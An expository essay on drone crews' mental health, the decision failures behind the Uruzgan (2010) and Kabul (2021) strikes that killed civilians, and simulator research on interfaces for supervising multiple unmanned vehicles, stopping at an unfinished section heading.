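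A more basic weakness of stressor lists is that they show how many people a problem affects, but not how badly. Almost everyone in a squadron works rotating shifts, while few may have seen a missile kill a bystander. Combat could therefore rank near the bottom of the list and still cause the worst individual cases. Ouma and colleagues similarly warn that some operators probably find strikes highly stressful, even though the group as a whole doesn't rank strikes first.

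Brandon Bryant, a well-known example, spent about five years as a sensor operator running drone cameras and saw 13 people killed, according to CBS News' *Emotional Toll Taxes Military Drone Operators Too*. Three years after his last mission, he had been diagnosed with PTSD and still had insomnia, depression and nightmares about those deaths. A shorter working week might have made him less tired, but he would still have seen people killed.

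Bryant may also be describing moral injury, which *The War You Never Leave* (2025) defines as the inner wound left by actions that violate a person's deeply held values. The two questionnaires in the 2010 and 2012 surveys measure distress and post-traumatic symptoms, and the Maslach questionnaire measures burnout. None includes a direct question about guilt over a strike, so a crew member could have a moral injury and still get an ordinary score on all three.

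Regression can help separate the causes because it estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The results for exhaustion differ from those for post-traumatic symptoms.

The known predictors of exhaustion all concern the job. Scheiman and colleagues cite research in which shift work, a person's role and time in that role predicted exhaustion. In another survey, of 905 active-duty operators, strain in people's work roles was strongly related to burnout, and support from teammates and leaders seemed to reduce the effect. These findings make a good case that working conditions are a cause, but they don't rule out combat, because the same analyses didn't also measure what each person had seen.

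Both kinds of cause matter for post-traumatic symptoms. In the analysis by Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, people who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent more than two years at their post were more likely to meet the criteria. These two factors explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and the researchers had no separate measure of killing. They treated all time spent watching live operations as exposure to war. The 2019 study did count events, and according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the predictors were working more than 50 hours a week, being in one's thirties, the number of events in which bystanders died, and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

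Long hours may also harm crews partly by exposing them to more combat. Someone who spends 60 hours a week at the screen will see more strikes than someone who spends 40, and will have less time to recover from them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the effect of the hours from the effect of the strikes. The 2006 resurvey of Predator pilots came closer to doing so, because a schedule change had altered their hours while the war went on.

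Hours, shifts and staffing probably cause most of the everyday exhaustion, and seeing deaths on screen probably adds a smaller number of severe cases. This applies to American crews who work far from danger and can go home after a shift. Many Ukrainian drone pilots work close enough to the front to come under fire, so the American rates and mix of causes may not hold for them.

### Does burnout make people worse at watching?

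Ouma and colleagues didn't measure performance, but they write that "it stands to reason" that burnout makes it worse. They may well be right, though they acknowledge that many exhausted operators may still be fit for duty. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues likewise call it reasonable to think that distress raises the risk of accidents. Neither survey compared people's scores with what they missed or got wrong at work.

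The Nellis study measured both exhaustion and performance, and its results don't support a simple link between them. Before their shifts, the exhausted crews did as well on reaction and arithmetic tests as rested pilots in other studies. Their performance fell only during the shift. However, people can often make an extra effort for a ten-minute test, and a sample of 28 may be too small to detect a moderate difference. The flying test was more worrying, because only one pilot reached the passing standard from an earlier study of the same simulator. The researchers suspect chronic fatigue, but they had no rested group flying the same manoeuvre for comparison.

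Crews often say they perform worse when tired. In the 12-hour squadron, about 62 percent of those who answered said fatigue affected their work. Another 36 percent said it didn't, though some of them relied on caffeine or walking around to stay alert. These answers concern fatigue more than burnout, and tired people may misjudge how well they're doing.

A night's sleep can relieve ordinary fatigue but may do little for burnout. The cynicism that comes with burnout might also harm oversight in a way that reaction tests can't detect. A supervisor who has stopped caring could press a button as quickly as ever but fail to question a doubtful target. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare changes in their burnout scores with their missed events and wrong decisions.

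The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a new study of drone crews' mental health. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the study must assess how far drone operators, sensor operators and intelligence staff suffer from post-traumatic stress, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety. Including moral injury would fill a gap in the earlier surveys. If the researchers also recorded how well the same people performed, they could test the assumption that burned-out crews make worse overseers.

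## How good are drone crews' decisions, and why do they fail?

There is no public record of how often drone crews judge a target correctly. The most detailed evidence on their decisions comes from two American strikes in Afghanistan that killed civilians, one in Uruzgan province in February 2010 and one in Kabul in August 2021. In both, trained people watched civilians on live video for hours and mistook them for attackers. According to the published findings, poor communication and a failure to question an early interpretation caused these mistakes. The findings don't list crew fatigue as a cause of either strike.

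### Uruzgan: how "children" became "possible children"

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces soldiers and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod, waiting for enough light to search it. About 5.5 kilometres to the north, civilians were travelling in two vehicles, later joined by a third. According to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), four groups tracked them for more than four hours: a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the soldiers on the ground.

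The soldiers suspected the people in the vehicles before they had evidence of a threat. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, six minutes after the vehicles flashed their lights, the soldiers told the gunship crew that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. To order a strike, he still needed a positive identification of weapons and an imminent threat. Much of the watching that followed was a search for those two things.

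The analysts in Florida could reach the Predator crew only by typed chat. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which a "screener" checked and sent to the mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada. The pilot then decided what to radio to the soldiers' air controller. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory based on the official investigation file, lets readers compare what the analysts typed with what the pilot told the controller.

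| Time | What the analysts typed | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon | A possible weapon, perhaps a rifle |
| 5:36 to 5:38 | At least one child, then two children | A possible rifle and two "possible children" |
| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving, and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing |

The pilot later told investigators that the crew said "possible" when they weren't sure of an analyst's report. The habit was reasonable, but they applied it unevenly. When the first report of a child arrived, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The record is also imperfect. The chat messages come from a printout that an intelligence sergeant read aloud to investigators. The sergeant maintained that everything had been only "possible" before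 the strike, but none of the messages read aloud included the word.

As people passed messages along, they dropped the doubt from reports of weapons, though they had added doubt to reports of children. At 5:36, two minutes after the crew reported a possible rifle, a command post in Kandahar logged the ground commander's report that surveillance had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. An hour later, a helicopter officer on the way to help radioed that there were two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. When asked about heavy weapons later in the morning, the Predator pilot said the crew hadn't seen any yet.

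The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal Special Forces term for an expected fight. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a report of troops already under fire. The crews took off believing a small team was about to be overrun.

### Ambiguous pictures and a fixed idea

The video was poor enough to support several readings. The pilot took a cold spot on each passenger's chest in the infrared image to be a weapon hidden under clothing. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator treated it as typical Taliban behaviour. When they got out without rifles, the crew supposed that the rifles had been left in the vehicles. Because the crew treated even the absence of weapons as a sign of concealment, nothing the passengers did could clear them.

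After two fast jets passed overhead, the vehicles turned away from Khod. The chief screener and one of her video analysts concluded that the vehicles were leaving the area, and she noted that they had driven past every road that led towards the soldiers. The mission intelligence coordinator replied that they might be circling round to attack from the side. The pilot told investigators that assuming this was the most conservative call, because it kept the soldiers safe. This surprised an officer on the investigating team, who took a conservative call to mean not firing. They disagreed about which mistake is worse, and a crew that feels responsible for the soldiers may judge this differently from a crew told to protect everyone in view.

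The analysts weren't always right. At about 7:30 the pilot relayed their count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children, but there were women in the vehicles. The soldiers' air controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. Without asking the analysts, the sensor operator guessed about 12. The analysts then agreed with him, and within minutes they changed their count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

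According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), a Kiowa helicopter, not the Predator, fired missiles and rockets at the three vehicles. Its crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports at least 15 dead.

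### Who could have stopped the Uruzgan strike?

The ground commander, who had the authority to order the attack or call it off, couldn't see the vehicles or the drone's video and relied on what the Predator crew told his controller. The helicopter crews who carried out the strike had no access to the video either. According to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015), nobody told them about adolescents or children.

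Officers at the command post in Kandahar had watched it on a large screen all night. The captain on duty was three weeks into the job and had little training, and his commanding officer called him barely adequate. He usually monitored eight to ten operations a night, although this was the main one. The three more senior officers were asleep, and he saw no reason to wake them. For two hours, while the ground commander grew more worried, nobody wrote in the mission log.

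A more experienced captain took over at 7:35 and fetched the unit's legal adviser. The adviser asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers, which was 12.8 kilometres, and told the commander in Kandahar that he saw no hostile act or intent. The officers agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. This was a sound decision, and carrying it out would probably have saved the passengers.

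The ground commander didn't know about it. The soldiers had probably switched off their satellite radio to save batteries. To reach him, Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew, who would have radioed the controller and asked him to have his commander turn on a satellite phone. The ground commander insisted that he had told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to clear the helicopters to fire, but the day captain insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had known. Investigators couldn't settle the matter because their transcripts of the commander's reports ended at 6:50.

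A colonel at Bagram Air Field had looked at the same video and reached the opposite conclusion from the legal adviser. He believed the vehicles were getting closer to the soldiers, so he telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. The vehicles were 15 kilometres from the soldiers when the helicopters hit them, almost three times as far as when the watchers first saw them. An icon in the corner of the video showed the direction of travel, and he admitted to investigators that he had missed it.

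Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". But he also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation, and he credited the ground commander with waiting several hours before acting. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. McHale also recommended banning the term "military-age male", because people had come to hear it as "enemy", and McChrystal agreed.

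### Kabul: the wrong white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans there. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie said that in 36 hours his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of the intelligence conflicted. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly, and another lead concerned a particular compound, which American forces were watching with as many as six Reaper drones.

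At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and was collecting his boss's laptop. He spent the day driving colleagues around and filling water containers to take home. The strike cell, a team of analysts and drone operators in Qatar, followed him for eight hours.

*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 pages of an internal investigation to show how analysts interpreted these errands. They thought a package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. They thought an "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance cameras. When the car entered its last courtyard, an official assumed that the man who shut the gate behind it was part of the plot. All of this was as consistent with an ordinary working day as with an attack, so it should barely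 have changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

The laptop bag had a more specific meaning because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to that house and car. Militants did fire rockets at the airport the next day, and according to Khan they launched them from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound.

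Ahmadi reached the courtyard at 16:51, and the missile struck at 16:53. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, McKenzie had delegated the authority to strike to the cell's commander, who needed "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be hurt. The ground commander at the airport asked several questions and agreed. The drone operators scanned the courtyard and saw only one man besides the driver. Seconds after the launch, they saw other figures, probably children, approaching the car, but it was too late to stop the strike.

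The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirmed that the strike killed three men and seven children. Sami Said, the inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who were directly involved. He found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He recommended procedures to counter the bias, better information sharing during missions and a review of how teams check for civilians. Careful study of the footage showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but he stressed that the team had no chance to study it that closely.

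The first interpretation also persisted after the strike. Witnesses saw a second, larger blast and took it as proof that the car had held explosives, but a propane tank most likely caused it. Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Three days later, America's most senior military officer still called the strike "righteous". The military acknowledged the mistake in mid-September, a week after the Times published its own investigation.

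### Was there really no time?

McKenzie told reporters that the strike wasn't rushed, but in the same briefing he said his forces had been under "extreme time pressure". Both statements are partly true, because the team had eight hours to form an opinion about the driver but only two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard.

The belief that the car was dangerous also added to the pressure. One person told investigators that new intelligence before the strike indicated that the airport attack would not come until the next day, but the team worried about losing the target. In Uruzgan, people who knew roughly how far away the vehicles were disagreed widely about how soon they could arrive. The ground commander thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. An officer in Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and a helicopter pilot about three hours. All these estimates assumed that the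 vehicles would turn round, which they showed no sign of doing.

Some of the urgency in Uruzgan was real. The gunship had to leave because it was low on fuel, and the soldiers were intercepting radio messages about fighters gathering nearby. The mistake was to treat the vehicles as part of that threat and rush the decision about them because of danger from other people.

### Why a larger audience didn't help

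Extra viewers are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose five people watch a video and each independently misreads it one time in five. All five will be wrong together only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Now suppose that in one case in ten, all five hear and believe the same false briefing. They will then be wrong together in at least one case in ten, and adding a sixth viewer who hears the same briefing won't change that.

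The Kabul strike fits this pattern. Six drones gave the team more pictures of the car, but everyone was already assuming that it was suspicious. The CIA was also following the car with a drone outside military control and observed children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact, as Khan confirms. This independent observation didn't reach the military team in time to prevent the launch. The pages of the investigation that the Times obtained mention the CIA drone but not the children.

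In Uruzgan, by contrast, the analysts in Florida and the legal adviser in Kandahar formed their own views, and both were right that the vehicles weren't closing in to attack. But each view had to pass through somebody who disagreed with it or through a chain of people who didn't know it mattered. The supervisor in Florida had doubled the staff in every position when the situation became more serious. More analysts could study the video more carefully, but they were still communicating with the same pilot through the same chat window.

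Agreement among viewers can also be misleading. The Predator pilot remarked that he would make a radio call, look at the chat and find that the analysts had said the same thing. He took this as support, but he and the analysts had seen the same blurred image, and each knew what the other was looking for, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than a second sighting from another angle.

In Kabul, too, supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. A typed message is easy to overlook while people are talking, and it doesn't show how strongly the writer holds an opinion. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a similarly scattered group in a 2011 case, involving Marines in Helmand province, a drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and an intelligence coordinator in California. The newspaper notes that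 drone video has made it much easier to tell friend from foe but can also prompt commanders to act before they understand what they are seeing.

### What accident reports mean by "human error"

Studies of crashes provide evidence from many more cases. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Grindley of 72 accidents involving medium and large drones in the decade before 2022. Grindley attributed 39 of them (54.2 percent) to human factors. *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2006) examined 221 US military drone mishaps over ten years and found human causes in about 60 percent.

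Tvaryanas and his co-authors used a scheme called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Someone reads each accident report and looks for causes at four levels. The Uruzgan strike wasn't a crash, but it makes a good example of how the coding works:

| Level | What it covers | Example from Uruzgan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people at the controls | The pilot didn't pass on the analysts' warning |
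| Preconditions | Their state, their equipment and how they communicate | Blurred video, and analysts limited to typed chat |
| Supervision | How leaders planned and oversaw the work | An inexperienced captain ran the night shift while his seniors slept |
| Organization | Resources, training and policy | The Army had moved the major who normally did the captain's job to other work |

One accident can have causes at every level, so attributing it to human factors doesn't mean the pilot was to blame. In the analysis of 221 mishaps, recurring problems above the level of unsafe acts contributed to more than half. In the Air Force's mishaps, operators' errors were statistically associated with the technological environment, which includes displays and controls, and with cognitive factors such as attention.

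Whether to attribute an accident to human error or design is often a matter of judgement. After a shift at Nellis, Predator pilots controlled airspeed much less accurately in a simulator whose display didn't show how fast the speed was changing. If one of them had crashed for this reason, someone classifying the accident could correctly have recorded the cause as pilot error, fatigue, a poor display or a demanding roster. A manager who considered only pilot error would retrain the pilot without fixing the display.

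The percentages are also a poor measure of how often people make mistakes. A fleet might have 100 accidents a year, half from engine failures and half from human error. If better engines halve the number of engine-failure accidents, the human share rises from 50 to 67 percent, even though the operators perform as before. To tell whether crews are getting better or worse, an analyst would need the number of human-error accidents per flight hour, and preferably also the number of errors that crews caught before any damage occurred.

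### Does asking for consent catch a machine's mistakes?

In both strikes, people misjudged the evidence themselves. Supervisors of automated systems also have to notice when the system's assessment of the evidence is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting errors in a simulator and counting how many of them participants catch.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. Participants worked under manual control, management by consent (the software waited for approval) and management by exception (the software went ahead unless they objected). The software's advice was always correct for some participants and wrong 5 percent of the time for others, and nobody knew in advance which kind they had. The researchers measured how efficiently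 people completed the mission and what share of the wrong advice they detected.

Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, plausibly because it relieved people of routine work but still gave them a moment to look at each decision. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust, however, also depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice. The experiment divided 12 people between two levels of reliability, so it is better evidence for the general advantage of consent than for any exact detection rate.

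Planted errors matter because overall accuracy can hide poor checking. If software makes 200 recommendations and 10 are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything catches no errors but is still right 95 percent of the time. One who catches half the errors without rejecting any good recommendations is right 97.5 percent of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that a high level of automation suits rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails. In new or uncertain conditions, the operator may not understand the situation well enough to tell whether the automation is working. In their experiment, operators had 30 seconds to veto an attack, but drones still attacked targets that commanders had cancelled. Management by consent, which requires the operator to approve each attack, would have prevented an attack that went ahead because the operator didn't respond, but not one that the operator approved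 by mistake.

Both strikes went ahead only after a commander had explicitly approved them, and in Kabul a second commander had asked questions first. The approval step ensured that someone made a decision, but it didn't give that person any information that the people proposing the strike lacked or had left out.

### The missing count of correct decisions

Like most investigations, these two started from a failure and left out the missions that went well. McKenzie made a related point about attacks his forces had prevented, telling reporters that their absence "should mean something" but that it was very difficult to prove a negative.

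We can't calculate how dangerous any of the shared features is without knowing how often it also appears in successful decisions. Suppose crews make 1,000 decisions, 10 of them disastrous, and in all 10 the crew settled on an interpretation early. If crews also settled early in 490 of the 990 good decisions, doing so carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, compared with zero when crews don't settle early. If they did so in all 990, settling early doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. We can't tell from two investigations, however thorough, which case is closer to the truth.

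Larger collections of cases don't solve the problem if they, too, contain only reports of harm. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* describes how the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 military reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Flawed intelligence and rushed targeting were recurring problems in these reports. The newspaper also found hundreds of deaths that the military hadn't counted, so the records omit failures as well as successes. The Kabul strike happened in a capital city, where reporters could quickly interview the victims' relatives and colleagues, but a similar mistake in a remote valley might have stayed on record as a success.

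Experts disagree about how far to generalize from the Kabul strike. Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from it, calling it a "very unique" strike made in self-defence under a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* rejects this and argues that there are problems in the basic methods. There was a similar dispute earlier over a 2018 study for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The study concluded that the military's targeting process had sufficient guidance and didn't raise the risk to civilians, but two members of the study team disagreed and called for more research.

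Said is right that one strike can't show how common such errors are, and a deliberate operation with days of preparation may well be safer. But the resemblance to Uruzgan weakens the claim that Kabul was unique. The strikes happened more than eleven years apart, with different aircraft, commanders and rules, yet in both a chat link and an early suspicion kept doubts from having much effect.

Some conclusions don't depend on knowing the failure rate. The Uruzgan file shows that the pilot changed the analysts' "children" to "possible children", which would have been a reporting fault even if the passengers had been armed. It also records good judgement by the analysts who questioned the flanking theory, the lawyer who asked for a distance and the helicopter crew who stopped firing. A fair measure of crews' decisions would count such interventions across ordinary missions, including those that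 came early enough to leave nothing to investigate.

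## Which interface designs helped?

The colonel who pressed for the Uruzgan strike missed an icon on his screen that showed which way the vehicles were heading, and nothing drew his attention to it. Researchers have tested several designs that might help with such problems, mostly in simulators. Colour-coded warnings helped operators notice faults, and displays of an automated planner's reasoning helped them reject bad plans. Group commands and less frequent requests for approval mainly saved work. Saving work doesn't necessarily help people catch errors, and few experiments measured both.

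### One command for a whole group

A play, a name borrowed from team sports, is a prepared group behaviour that an operator starts with one command, leaving the details to the machines. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who developed the idea in the 2000s, saw it as a kind of delegation in which the supervisor decides how much to specify. For example, an operator could order a search of a valley and let the software choose the drones, routes and timing. They could also require one drone to stay away from a village and leave the rest to the software.

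Plays mainly help supervisors act. With a play, a supervisor can send eight drones to search with one command instead of eight, so each drone needs less interaction time. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. People who could both call plays and direct robots one by one completed more missions, and finished them sooner, than people limited to one method. The ability to override a play therefore seems an important part of its value.

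Pilots seem to want even more freedom in choosing how to control drones. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots switch between four modes during a mission, from manual control to plays. The results were promising, but participants wanted to combine several modes within a single task.

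More modes can also confuse operators. In another experiment by Calhoun's group, people assigned sensor tasks to drones and planned the drones' routes. They did better at both jobs when the software had the same degree of autonomy in each. When the degrees differ, an operator can lose track of which decisions the software will make alone and which are waiting for approval.

A play can also hide problems. A display that shows only "search in progress" won't reveal that one of eight drones is searching the wrong field. The OFFSET commanders also found that plays save much less effort when an operator has to sort out the members of a group individually. Designers therefore need to pair plays with a display that shows which vehicles aren't doing what the play requires.

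### Warnings that point out faults

Porat and colleagues worked on such a display with five experienced military drone operators. At first, each operator monitored five simulated drones using a paper checklist. The screen showed 13 numbers about the health of one drone at a time, and the operator had to compare each with the acceptable range for that stage of the flight. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, so checking all five took about 25. The operators found the work exhausting in less than an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

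The researchers then changed the software to mark each value as normal, a warning or a fault, and to show all the drones on the screen at once.

| | Paper checklist, 5 drones | Marked values, 5 or 10 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check one drone | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to notice a fault | Usually late | About 5 seconds for most faults |
| Time to find the cause | 13 minutes | No improvement |
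| Time to notice a drone off its route | 3 minutes | No improvement |

The new display helped only with problems the software could detect. It compared each number with its acceptable range, so a bad value stood out immediately. It didn't show why the value was bad, and operators still had to spot a drone straying from its route by looking at its position on a map. On the three tests of oversight, the display greatly improved noticing for one kind of problem but did little for understanding.

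Porat and colleagues then grouped the numbers into four categories, such as engine and communications, and gradually increased the fleet from 10 drones to 20. They concluded that an experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15. However, they had removed the location data from this version, so the figure applies to monitoring the drones' health but not to checking whether they are flying where they should.

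The same five people used every version in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but it's unlikely to explain a drop from minutes to 5 seconds. The researchers introduced the two changes together, so it's harder to say which mattered more.

### Timelines that show clashes

A timeline typically gives each vehicle a row and draws its upcoming tasks as bars. An operator can see that two drones will each need a decision at 14:20 without comparing lists of times. This should help operators foresee what comes next, which is part of situation awareness.

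There is little evidence that timelines do this in practice. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, the timeline group attacked fewer cancelled targets than the group with a text schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant, and adding warnings about busy periods backfired.

A shared timeline could also let one team member spot a clash that another is about to create. The four-drone experiment couldn't test this because each participant worked alone.

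### Displays that explain a plan

Supervisors of many vehicles often have to judge a plan instead of a single action. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a display for comparing plans in the MIT simulator also used in the boredom experiment. It draws separate shapes for the current plan, the planner's proposal and the operator's own version. Colour fills each shape according to how much ground the vehicles would search and how many high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would complete, so the fullest shape represents the best plan.

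The operator can also ask "what if" questions by dragging a task into the middle of the screen. If the vehicles can fit the task in, the shape for the operator's version changes to show the effect on everything else. If they can't, because of time, fuel or more important tasks, the task pops back out.

The shapes let operators compare plans quickly, but they show a plan's expected results, not the reasons behind it. A plan can also look good only because the planner has left out something important. Designers usually decide in advance what a planner should optimize and how to weight each goal. Toupet and co-authors point out that this can make the planner seem opaque and work poorly when a mission's priorities change. They modified the simulator so that operators could choose what the planner took into account.

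*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, tested whether explanations help. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. One version of the display gave basic information about the plans, a second added the software's reasoning, and a third also included its forecasts and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the software lacked information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

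People accepted more good recommendations and rejected more bad ones as the display explained more, with no measurable increase in workload or response time. This is stronger evidence that the explanations improved oversight than a rise in trust would be, because people who only trusted the software more would also have accepted more bad recommendations.

The errors in that experiment were frequent, and participants had the information they needed to recognize them. When software is wrong only once in 200 times, people may stop reading the explanations. An explanation can also repeat a mistake convincingly. For example, if the software has misidentified a truck, its reasons for following it may still be logical.

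An uncertainty display is useful only if the operator acts on it. The MIT simulator greyed out parts of the map where undiscovered targets might be, and the obvious response was to send a vehicle there. FleetScape, the mixed-reality system by Xu and colleagues, colours the points of a building scan by confidence level, so a pilot can see which walls may need another pass. Neither study compared its display with one that didn't show uncertainty.

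### How often should a planner ask for approval?

The planner in the MIT simulator could produce a better plan about every ten seconds, though by its own scoring even a 1 percent improvement counted as better. Having to approve each one would have left the operator little time for anything else. If, for example, reviewing a plan takes 12 seconds, a request every 30 seconds takes up 40 percent of the operator's time, and one every 2 minutes takes up 10 percent. But with a longer gap between requests, the vehicles may follow an outdated plan for longer.

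*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes an experiment to find a good compromise on how often to offer operators a new plan. Thirty-one people each supervised two search drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, in varying order, in which a green button and a sound announced a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The vehicles followed the last approved plan until the operator approved another, so ignoring a request didn't stop the mission.

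More frequent requests raised workload and worsened overall performance. People who ignored the requests and kept replanning on their own initiative also increased their workload and used the vehicles less effectively. About 35 percent of participants said the planner frustrated them.

Only nine of the 31 consistently reviewed plans when asked. They played more video games than average and had no military experience, and they performed significantly better than the rest. To find out what people added to the planner's work, Cummings, How and colleagues compared these nine with an operator who approved every plan within about half a second and never added a search area.

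| Measure | Effect of guiding the planner instead of always agreeing |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, with a significant difference at 30 and 45 seconds but not at 120 |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Time targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The nine changed about 30 percent of the planner's proposals. They improved the search by recognizing which areas were worth visiting and when to return. Tracking depended on fast calculations, which the planner already handled well. A supervisor's effort therefore seems most useful where the planner can look only a few steps ahead or lacks relevant knowledge, and approving routine details wastes much of it.

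Most people would probably gain less, because the researchers chose the nine for their cooperation with the planner and knew they had performed best. The comparison also doesn't show how much the plan display contributed, because some of the benefit may have come from adding search areas on the map, which the always-agreeing operator never did.

These nine people were busy 44 percent of the time on average, well below the 70 percent planning limit, and the differences between intervals weren't significant (p = 0.080). This is consistent with the finding that frequent requests raised workload across all 31. The people who coped best may have been less sensitive to the interval, and nine is too few to rule out a real difference.

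### Letting operators set the pace

Because so many people had ignored the fixed requests, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) added a dial that set the interval between requests from 1 to 360 seconds or turned them off. Twenty-nine people who already knew the simulator each completed three 15-minute sessions, with initial intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

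| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Median of each person's average interval | Average workload rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 2.83 |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 2.69 |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 2.76 |

Operators used the dial in 62 percent of the sessions but tended to stay near the interval they started with, so a default setting can influence even people who are free to change it. Those who started at 120 seconds were the most likely to change the interval, and Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may have made the long gap hard to tolerate.

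Neither the workload ratings nor the share of time people were busy differed significantly between the starting intervals. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators keep their workload steady. This is plausible, because fixed requests had produced a difference in the earlier experiment. But the new study had no group with fixed requests, and its participants had more experience with the simulator, so something other than the dial may explain the result.

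Performance depended on the starting interval. People found the fewest targets and tracked them worst when the interval started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. The reason isn't clear, because the starting interval had no significant effect on how often people opened the plan display, and a person's average interval over the session didn't correlate with any measure of performance. Frequent alerts may have distracted people even when they didn't respond, or the first few minutes may have been especially important. The result is a good reason to avoid a very short default, but it doesn't establish that 45 seconds is right for other systems.

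Even within one mission, the best replanning interval may depend on the operator's priorities. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, much as in the boredom experiment. An operator who cares most about tracking known targets should probably replan less often than one who wants to destroy them.

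The dial also didn't improve performance overall. It may mainly help operators avoid getting too many requests when they are busy with something more urgent. But adjusting the dial also takes attention, which operators are least likely to have to spare when they need to adjust it.

### Help that adjusts to the operator

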